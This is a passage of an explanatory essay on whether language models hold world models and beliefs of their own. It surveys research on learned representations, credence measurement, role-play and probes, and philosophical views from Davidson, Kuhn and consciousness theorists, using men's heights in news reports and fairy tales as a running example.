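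Language models have an advantage here, because people write about interventions. Textbooks describe experiments, and parents write that years of basketball did not make their child taller. A language model could therefore give "tall" a probability of 67% after "The pupil plays basketball" and 20% after "The school picked a pupil at random and made her play". Both would be ordinary conditional probabilities in one learned distribution over texts. That distribution can contain correct expectations about interventions, but only to the extent that the writers knew the answers or the model can infer them from the text. Researchers can test for this by comparing prompts that report a choice with prompts that report a random assignment, preferably for an effect that people seldom discuss.

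### When training recovers the true structure

Observations alone underdetermine the world's structure, but under some assumptions about the world, training is guaranteed to find it. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove such a result for LeJEPA, a training method related to V-JEPA's.

Suppose a list of hidden numbers z, such as positions and brightnesses, describes the world, and an unknown and possibly very complicated process turns z into an image. LeJEPA trains an encoder to turn images back into lists of numbers. The training pushes the encoder to give similar lists to images from neighbouring moments, and to make the lists as a whole follow a standard bell curve in every direction. The bell-curve requirement stops the encoder from giving every image the same list.

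The theorem assumes that the hidden numbers are independent, that each follows a standard bell curve, and that they change from one moment to the next by

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

where ρ is between 0 and 1, and the noise is also a standard bell curve. The best possible encoder then recovers z exactly, apart from a rotation or reflection.

Curved distortions of a hidden number z are harder to predict from one moment to the next than z itself. A straight copy of z has a correlation of ρ with its next value, a quadratic distortion has ρ², and a cubic one has ρ³. If ρ is 0.9 and a tenth of an output's variance comes from a quadratic distortion, the correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.891, slightly less than the 0.9 of a straight copy. Training that rewards similarity between neighbouring moments therefore pushes out every curved distortion.

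Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for worlds whose hidden numbers are independent, keep the same overall distribution, and change by a predictable amount plus independent noise. In these worlds, the bell curve is the only distribution for which the method always recovers z in this way. The researchers acknowledge that whether the real world's hidden numbers follow bell curves can't be determined from observations alone. It is also doubtful that these numbers are independent, since taller people, for example, tend to be heavier.

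In artificial worlds that meet the conditions, recovery was almost perfect, with an R² above 0.999 for as many as 4,096 hidden numbers. Recovery can be much worse when the conditions aren't met. For a simulated robot arm with two joints, R² reached 0.95 when the researchers drew the joint angles from bell curves, but never exceeded 0.5 when the angles came from a robot pursuing goals. Purposeful data also produced less coherent maps of Manhattan and Othello boards than random data did, though for a different reason. In all three cases, random behaviour covered the possibilities more evenly.

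The theorem has other limits. It applies to the best possible encoder, with unlimited data and as many outputs as hidden numbers, although a further result shows that small departures from the two training aims cause only small errors. It covers states, so a model of what actions do has to be learned separately. Because of the rotation, one output may be 0.8 times a position plus 0.6 times a brightness. *DSReg* (2026), a follow-up that tries to recover each hidden number separately, calls the original guarantee the weaker kind and notes that this sort of training doesn't use the likelihood of the observations. The theorem therefore shows that a system can recover the structure of the world without learning a distribution over observations, but not that a language model's learned distribution recovers that structure.

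### What evidence supports each claim

| Claim about a model | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| It has an accurate distribution over observations | Its probabilities match frequencies in new data, including after unusual but relevant information | Plausible samples, or a correct most likely answer |
| Its distribution implies a coherent world | Different descriptions of the same situation lead to the same expectations, and predictions survive detours | Nearly every next step is legal |
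| An internal state stands for the world | A simple function recovers the state from the activations but not from the input or output, and changing the state changes the output as it should | A probe that predicts the state, with no comparison and no intervention |
| It uses that state for new tasks | After a few examples, it treats cases with the same state alike and tells different states apart | High accuracy on the original task |
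| It knows what actions do | It predicts the results of randomly assigned actions, including ones that people rarely choose | It predicts what happens after actions that people chose for their own reasons |
| Its training recovers the true structure | A proof whose assumptions fit the case, and successful recovery where the hidden state is known | A proof for a different kind of world or training |

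## Deciding whether the expectation is the model's own

A weather forecasting program can give a 70% chance of rain, and no one thinks it has an opinion about the weather. A language model's probabilities might be like that, however accurate they are, or they might be credences, which are degrees of belief. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain is fairly confident that it will rain.

Suppose a researcher gives one model two openings. The first comes from a news report: "Police are looking for a man whose height is". The second comes from a fairy tale: "Once upon a time there lived a man whose height was". Here are some invented probabilities for what follows:

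| Height | News report | Fairy tale |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 cm | practically 0 | 15% |
| 50 to 140 cm | 0.5% | 10% |
| 140 to 210 cm | 99% | 50% |
| Over 210 cm | 0.5% | 25% |

The same network produced both columns. If these probabilities are its degrees of belief about men, those beliefs seem to contradict each other, because one column implies that 15% of men are shorter than the length of a cat and the other implies that practically none are.

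### Probabilities as literal degrees of belief

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers usually mean it literally when they report how confident a language model is. They think that models may well have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive. They also doubt that the usual measurements would find them. One problem is that a token probability is assigned to a word, whereas a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, which can be true or false.

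Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose a way to get from one to the other. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?", and add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing and all the ways of disagreeing. Then

credence in p = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

If the model gives probability 0.6 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.2 to "no" and its equivalents, and 0.2 to evasive answers, its credence is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

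Keeling and Street consider nearly the same formula and reject it because it leaves out answers such as "probably", which also express an attitude to the question, and because it can give different results when the question is reworded. Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged answers deliberately, so that a researcher can check whether the model's hedges match its credence. That is a reasonable answer to the objection about hedges, but it doesn't address the one about rewording.

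On this account, the 15% in the fairy tale isn't a credence about men, because nobody has asked the model whether anything is true. The researcher would have to ask "Is it the case that some men are shorter than 50 cm?" The answer might still depend on whether she asks in the middle of the story or in a new conversation, and the formula doesn't specify which answer counts.

Hofweber and colleagues think that base models generally have no beliefs, even if they contain a world model. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas a base model's internal states are defective only if they lead to poor predictions of text. A false picture of the world is therefore not a defect in a base model if it predicts the text well. Training that rewards truthful answers can change this, so they think post-trained models may have beliefs.

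In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) object to a related argument, that a system trained only to predict text can't know anything. They point out that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. Evolution favoured reproduction, yet people ended up with many true beliefs. The comparison also poses a problem for Hofweber and colleagues, because we still call a false belief a mistake even if it helped our ancestors reproduce, which is all that evolution favoured.

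If Hofweber and colleagues are right, however, base models have no beliefs, although they preserve the spread of heights in their training data better than post-trained models, which may have beliefs but tend to repeat one height.

### Belief as a useful description

Interpretationists instead hold that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that being predictable isn't enough. A clock is perfectly predictable, but we gain nothing by treating it as a rational agent.

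Language models can refer to new things, for instance by making up a name. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that beliefs, desires and intentions explain this behaviour more easily than details of the network do. If that is right, anyone who finds interpretationism at all plausible should become more confident that models have beliefs.

One can also treat belief as a convenient summary of a model's responses and leave open whether the model really has any beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well this works, using 500 cases in each of three areas. The model had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, they asked for 16 responses,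 including stated probabilities, decisions and bets. They then inferred a single number, the supposed degree of belief, from some of the responses and used it to predict others.

For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. A single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Weaker models were less consistent. Many needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in terms of costs, although some people do too.

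In a description of this kind, the model has one view of how tall men are and gives two heights because it is doing two different jobs. If so, when the researcher interrupts the fairy tale to ask how long a bed her male guest will need, the model should answer about two metres. If no single view of men's heights could predict the model's answers to such questions, there would be no point in crediting the model with one.

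All of Smolin and Wilder's prompts asked about matters of fact, so their results don't show what the models do in a story. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs. A model that predicts what a well-informed assistant would write should be just as consistent as one that has beliefs.

### Predictions that belong to no one

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a base model as a simulator that can play any number of characters. They say the simulator has no beliefs of its own, though its characters can appear to have them, as characters in a play do.

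A person playing 20 questions picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot can answer each question consistently without ever having picked one. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its answers.

On this view, the model predicts both the believable height a reporter would give and the tiny one a storyteller might give, and beyond these predictions there is no fact about which height the model believes.

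Other writers accept part of this view. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a language model to an author and a chatbot's assistant to one of the author's characters. They think it makes sense to speak of the assistant's beliefs, but are more cautious about the model's. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that talk of belief is misleading for a bare model, which does nothing by itself, but becomes more appropriate for the larger systems people build from it. Dung and Thormann (2026) argue that researchers use "roleplay" in different and possibly contradictory ways.

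The view explains whose words the model is predicting, but not how it predicts them. Information about how tall men are would help the model predict both the reporter's text and the storyteller's, because a thumb-sized hero will surprise the other characters in the story. Hubinger and colleagues also treat the model as a predictor, and they speak of its beliefs about the world. The information about real men might belong to the model even if the 15% belongs to an imagined storyteller.

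Errors may help to distinguish a model that predicts a character from one that is the character. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* points out that a predictor should reproduce the character's mistakes, even when they work against the character's goals. For example, a researcher could have a model play a tailor who overestimates everyone's height by 10 cm, then ask it for suit measurements. A model that is predicting the tailor should add the 10 cm, even though the suit would then be too long.

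### What happens when a model plays a part

The experiment closest to the fairy tale is in Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters, such as Charles Darwin in 1882, and looked at false statements the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. They also trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations.

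When prompted to play the character, the model answered in character every time it was asked who it was, but the probe classified the statements almost the same way as before. Training the model on 300 answers in character moved the character's false beliefs up by only 0.05 on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. When someone challenged these claims, the model defended them 14% of the time. When challenged about the aether, the trained "Darwin" stayed in character but conceded that physics was beyond his competence.

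More thorough character training had a larger effect. The false beliefs moved up by 0.12, and the model defended them 62% of the time. So playing a character can leave a model's internal classification of facts almost unchanged, but developers can also train a character thoroughly enough to change it.

The probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. After the lighter training, the character's false beliefs scored 0.43, so they must have been near 0.38 beforehand, well above the average false statement. This would matter less for a claim about a man the height of a thumb, which doesn't sound plausible outside a story. If the same pattern holds for fairy tales, opening with "Once upon a time" will change the heights the model writes, but the model will still classify "Some men are shorter than 50 cm" as false.

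A probe can find a height in the activations without showing whose height it is. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red". The models could answer correctly about both Anna and the cup, but the stored colour wasn't marked as either Anna's belief or the truth. They made that distinction later, when they processed the question. A probe that finds "15 cm" during the fairy tale may therefore have found the hero's height, with nothing to mark it as fiction.

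Storytellers don't assert what they write, and models can recognise the difference between saying something and asserting it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Both halves could be true, but the sentence is absurd as a sincere statement. It makes sense if the speaker is reading the first half from a worksheet and adding a comment. Across 12 models, having the speaker read aloud raised acceptance of such sentences by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. For ordinary sentences, the increases were 6 and 15 points.

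The models seem to have learned this as a rule about sentences. Zheng and colleagues asked them what a speaker could say in various situations, and separately which situations a speaker might be in, and the answers were inconsistent. Some models also named G. E. Moore, the philosopher who discovered the puzzle, in most of their reasoning. So being able to classify a sentence as recited is weak evidence that a model keeps track of what it would itself assert.

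### Coherence, stability and use

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for an internal state to count as a belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The state is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** It gives compatible answers to related claims, and the same answer when only the wording changes.
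- **Uniformity.** The network represents truth in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and heights.
- **Use.** The network relies on the state to decide what to write.

No single requirement is enough to show that an expectation is the model's own. Herrmann and Levinstein retested a probe that had recognised true statements with more than 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so it had been detecting something other than truth. In ordinary test sentences, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being believed by most Westerners.

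In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied the four requirements to several models. Large models did well on accuracy, and changing their activations along the probe's direction reliably changed their behaviour, but coherence was only moderate. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) say that methods that look for beliefs inside a network are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behaviour. It is therefore safer to combine these methods with behavioural evidence.

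For the man in the news report and the man in the fairy tale, a combined test might look like this:

| Test | What to ask or change | Result that suggests a belief about real men |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Is he taller than 180 cm? Is he 180 cm or shorter? | The two credences add up to about 1, however one words the questions |
| Stability | Ask about real men before, during and after the story | The answers stay the same while the story's heights vary |
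| Use | Ask for a bed length, a doorway height or a bet | The choices fit the probabilities that the model states |
| Internal use | Alter the activations that mark claims about height as true or false | The advice about beds and doorways changes to match |

A rational person can give a height one probability in a news report and another in a fairy tale, so the two columns of probabilities aren't incoherent by themselves. They would be incoherent only if they gave incompatible answers about the same men.

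Exact coherence is too strict a requirement. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little of it in the models it tested, but argues that approximate coherence is enough to make a formal theory of belief useful. To test whether a model uses its beliefs when making decisions, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asks for the beliefs and decisions in separate conversations. This is sensible because a model that has just written "175 cm" may choose a bed just to match that answer.

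Two conversations with the same network can end in noticeably different beliefs. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This raises the question of what the belief belongs to. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider three candidates for what would have the mind, if anything does: the network's activity in a single conversation, a character within that conversation, or a character that persists across conversations. Anyone who reports "the model's expectation" has to average over conversations or pick one.

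### A state that encodes an average and a spread

To compare expectations about height, we need a state that represents an average and a spread, not just one that marks sentences as true or false. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found such states in a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and tracked how they change with evidence. They were studying how a model represents a posterior, the distribution someone holds after seeing evidence.

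Researchers gave a model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, its probabilities for the next number came close to the true curve. The model's activations moved along a smooth, curved path as the average of the list varied, and along another path as the spread varied.

When the average jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's predictions followed quickly. Their spread widened at first and took about 300 more numbers to return to normal, as one might expect of someone who was briefly unsure.

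Sarfati and colleagues also changed the activations directly, aiming for an average of 500. Moving them in a straight line from the state for 300 towards the state for 700 made the spread too wide, while following the bent path kept it about right. This is good evidence that the network uses these states, because changing them changes the predictions systematically.

It is less clear what the states are beliefs about. After seeing 1,000 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, a Bayesian would be unsure of the average by only about 3, but would still expect the next number to vary by 100. The experiment measures expectations about the next number. They came from a list in the prompt, whereas an expectation about men's heights would have to come from training. A researcher could look for a similar path when the prompt contains no list, and check whether the fairy tale and the news report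 put the model at different points on it.

### Holding people to the same standards

People wouldn't pass a strict version of these tests. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1983), most people judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. People also change their decisions when someone describes the same choice differently. We still say that people have beliefs, so small inconsistencies don't show that a model has none.

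An adult who is asked how tall Tom Thumb was will say a few centimetres. We don't take this as the adult's view of human height, because we know what the same person says and does outside stories. The adult buys beds of the usual length, remembers buying them, and can say that Tom Thumb isn't real.

A base model has no obvious equivalent of being outside a story. A news report is just another kind of text to it, and we prefer the answer it gives there because we know that reporters try to be accurate. A post-trained model is closer to the human case because it normally answers as the same assistant. If that assistant gives steady answers about real men and acts on them, even in the middle of a fairy tale, its behaviour gives us much the same reason to credit it with a belief as a stranger's behaviour would. We have a further reason in the stranger's case that doesn't apply to the model, because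 we know the stranger has a brain like ours.

### Brains that predict and minds that sample

Some theories of the brain make the comparison closer. On the Bayesian view, people combine prior expectations with evidence, much as the students did when they predicted life spans and film takings. Predictive processing, a theory that the philosopher Andy Clark and others have developed, adds an account of how the brain might do this. In this theory, the brain has a generative model of what causes its sensations and constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain revises its guess about the cause or prompts the body to act.

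Suppose you see the top of a man's head move along behind a wall. Your brain's guess about his height depends on the wall's height, the distance and how tall men usually are. If he steps out on stilts, the error is large and the guess changes at once. The brain's model is generative in the same sense as a language model, except that it predicts sensations rather than text. Researchers still dispute whether brains work this way or only behave as if they did.

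Sanborn and Chater (2016), in *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities*, suggest that a mind can behave roughly like a Bayesian without representing any probabilities, by drawing samples, which means calling possibilities to mind. Its answers would obey the laws of probability if it drew unlimited samples, but with only a few they go wrong in characteristic ways. This is how Sanborn and Chater explain mistakes like the one about Linda.

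Suppose that 1.8% of adults are taller than 190 cm, and someone estimates this share by thinking of five adults. If each is drawn at random, there is a 91% chance that none is that tall, which makes the estimate zero. Otherwise, the estimate is at least 20%. Estimates from many people would average to the correct 1.8%, even though no individual would estimate 1.8%.

A language model calculates an exact probability for each possible next token and then samples one. In Sanborn and Chater's account, the mind samples without ever calculating such probabilities. But the model needn't calculate a distribution over heights, so it can produce heights with certain frequencies without representing how those heights are distributed. This is quite close to what Sanborn and Chater propose for people.

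Whether people and models have the same kind of expectations depends on how we define "expectation". If it is a tendency to produce guesses with certain frequencies and revise them in light of evidence, people and language models can both have expectations, though through different mechanisms. If it has to be a stored set of probabilities, people may have none. If it has to be a prediction of one's own sensations, a model trained only on text has none. Comparing answers can only test for expectations in the first sense.

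### When the concepts differ

So far, the comparison has assumed that the model and the person mean the same thing by "man" or "person", but they might not. Suppose that for a model, 2% of "people" are fairy-tale heroes 5 cm tall, and the rest are real adults whose heights follow a bell curve around 169 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Its average for "people" will be 165.7 cm and its standard deviation will be 25 cm. If a volunteer has the same expectations about real adults but thinks only of them, the model will seem to expect people to be shorter and far more varied than the volunteer does.

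The philosopher Donald Davidson examined this kind of difference in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He gives the example of a friend who sees a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar type of two-masted sailing boat. The friend may have misjudged where the second mast is, but if he has a good view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently. We have to work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time, and we can do so only by assuming that they are right about most things.

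Davidson concludes that we could never have good reason to say that someone's concepts are completely different from ours. If we couldn't translate any of what a creature said, we would have no grounds for thinking that it was speaking or had beliefs. If we can translate most of it, we agree on enough to identify any remaining differences. Herrmann and Levinstein note that Davidson makes such agreement a condition of having beliefs at all, so they begin with statements that a model ought to get right.

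Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, replied in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983) that understanding a language doesn't require translating it into one's own. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning with a substance called phlogiston. No modern term means what they meant by it, and no single phrase can replace the word everywhere, but a historian can still learn to use it as they did. Kuhn thinks translation usually fails for only a small group of terms, so most of the vocabulary stays the same and the theories can still be compared.

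Davidson and Kuhn would give similar advice to a researcher comparing expectations about height. Before comparing distributions, she should ask the model and the volunteers whether a newborn baby, a giant in a story or a statue counts as a person. If they disagree, she can ask about a group they both recognise, such as living adults, and report the difference in concepts separately.

Kuhn's point matters more when a model has categories that people lack. A direction in its activations might group together kinds of text that we have no word for. A researcher might learn to predict when the direction will be active, as Kuhn's historian learns to use "phlogiston", but would have no human expectation to compare it with. Davidson's argument doesn't rule this out, because a system that we can interpret in general may still contain some states that we can't interpret.

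### From expectations to experience

When philosophers see a world model as a sign of a mind, by "mind" they usually mean beliefs and other attitudes. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models meet the main conditions that several theories set for representing the world. Beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, so a world model alone is not enough to show that a language model has a mind. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for these dispositions inconclusive.

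Whether a model has expectations of its own is a separate question from whether it is conscious. A state is conscious, in the sense meant here, if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is for someone startled by a giant. Keeling and Street point out that one can define credences by their role in a system, and so accept that a language model has them while denying that it has any experiences.

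Some researchers treat beliefs as evidence relevant to consciousness. In 2023, Butlin, Long and colleagues listed indicators of consciousness based on scientific theories. One indicator is that a system's beliefs guide its actions and that it updates them by monitoring its own thinking. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) tests models for this indicator. The list also includes predictive coding, the kind of processing that predictive-processing theories describe. But the strength of any indicator as evidence depends on the theory behind it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who favours a predictive account of the brain, links experience to the brain's predictions about the state of a living body. On his view, a model's accurate text prediction would be little reason to expect it to have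 experiences.

A match with people's expectations is much weaker evidence than these indicators. A few lines of code that store an average of 175.1 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm could match a well-informed person's expectations about American men's heights almost perfectly, yet nobody thinks that this program experiences anything.

Even in people, an expectation can affect behavior without being a conscious thought. Someone who steps onto a stopped escalator often stumbles, because the body has prepared for movement that the person knows won't come.

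A mismatch would not count against experience either. The students who thought that pharaohs reigned for 30 years were conscious even though they were badly wrong.
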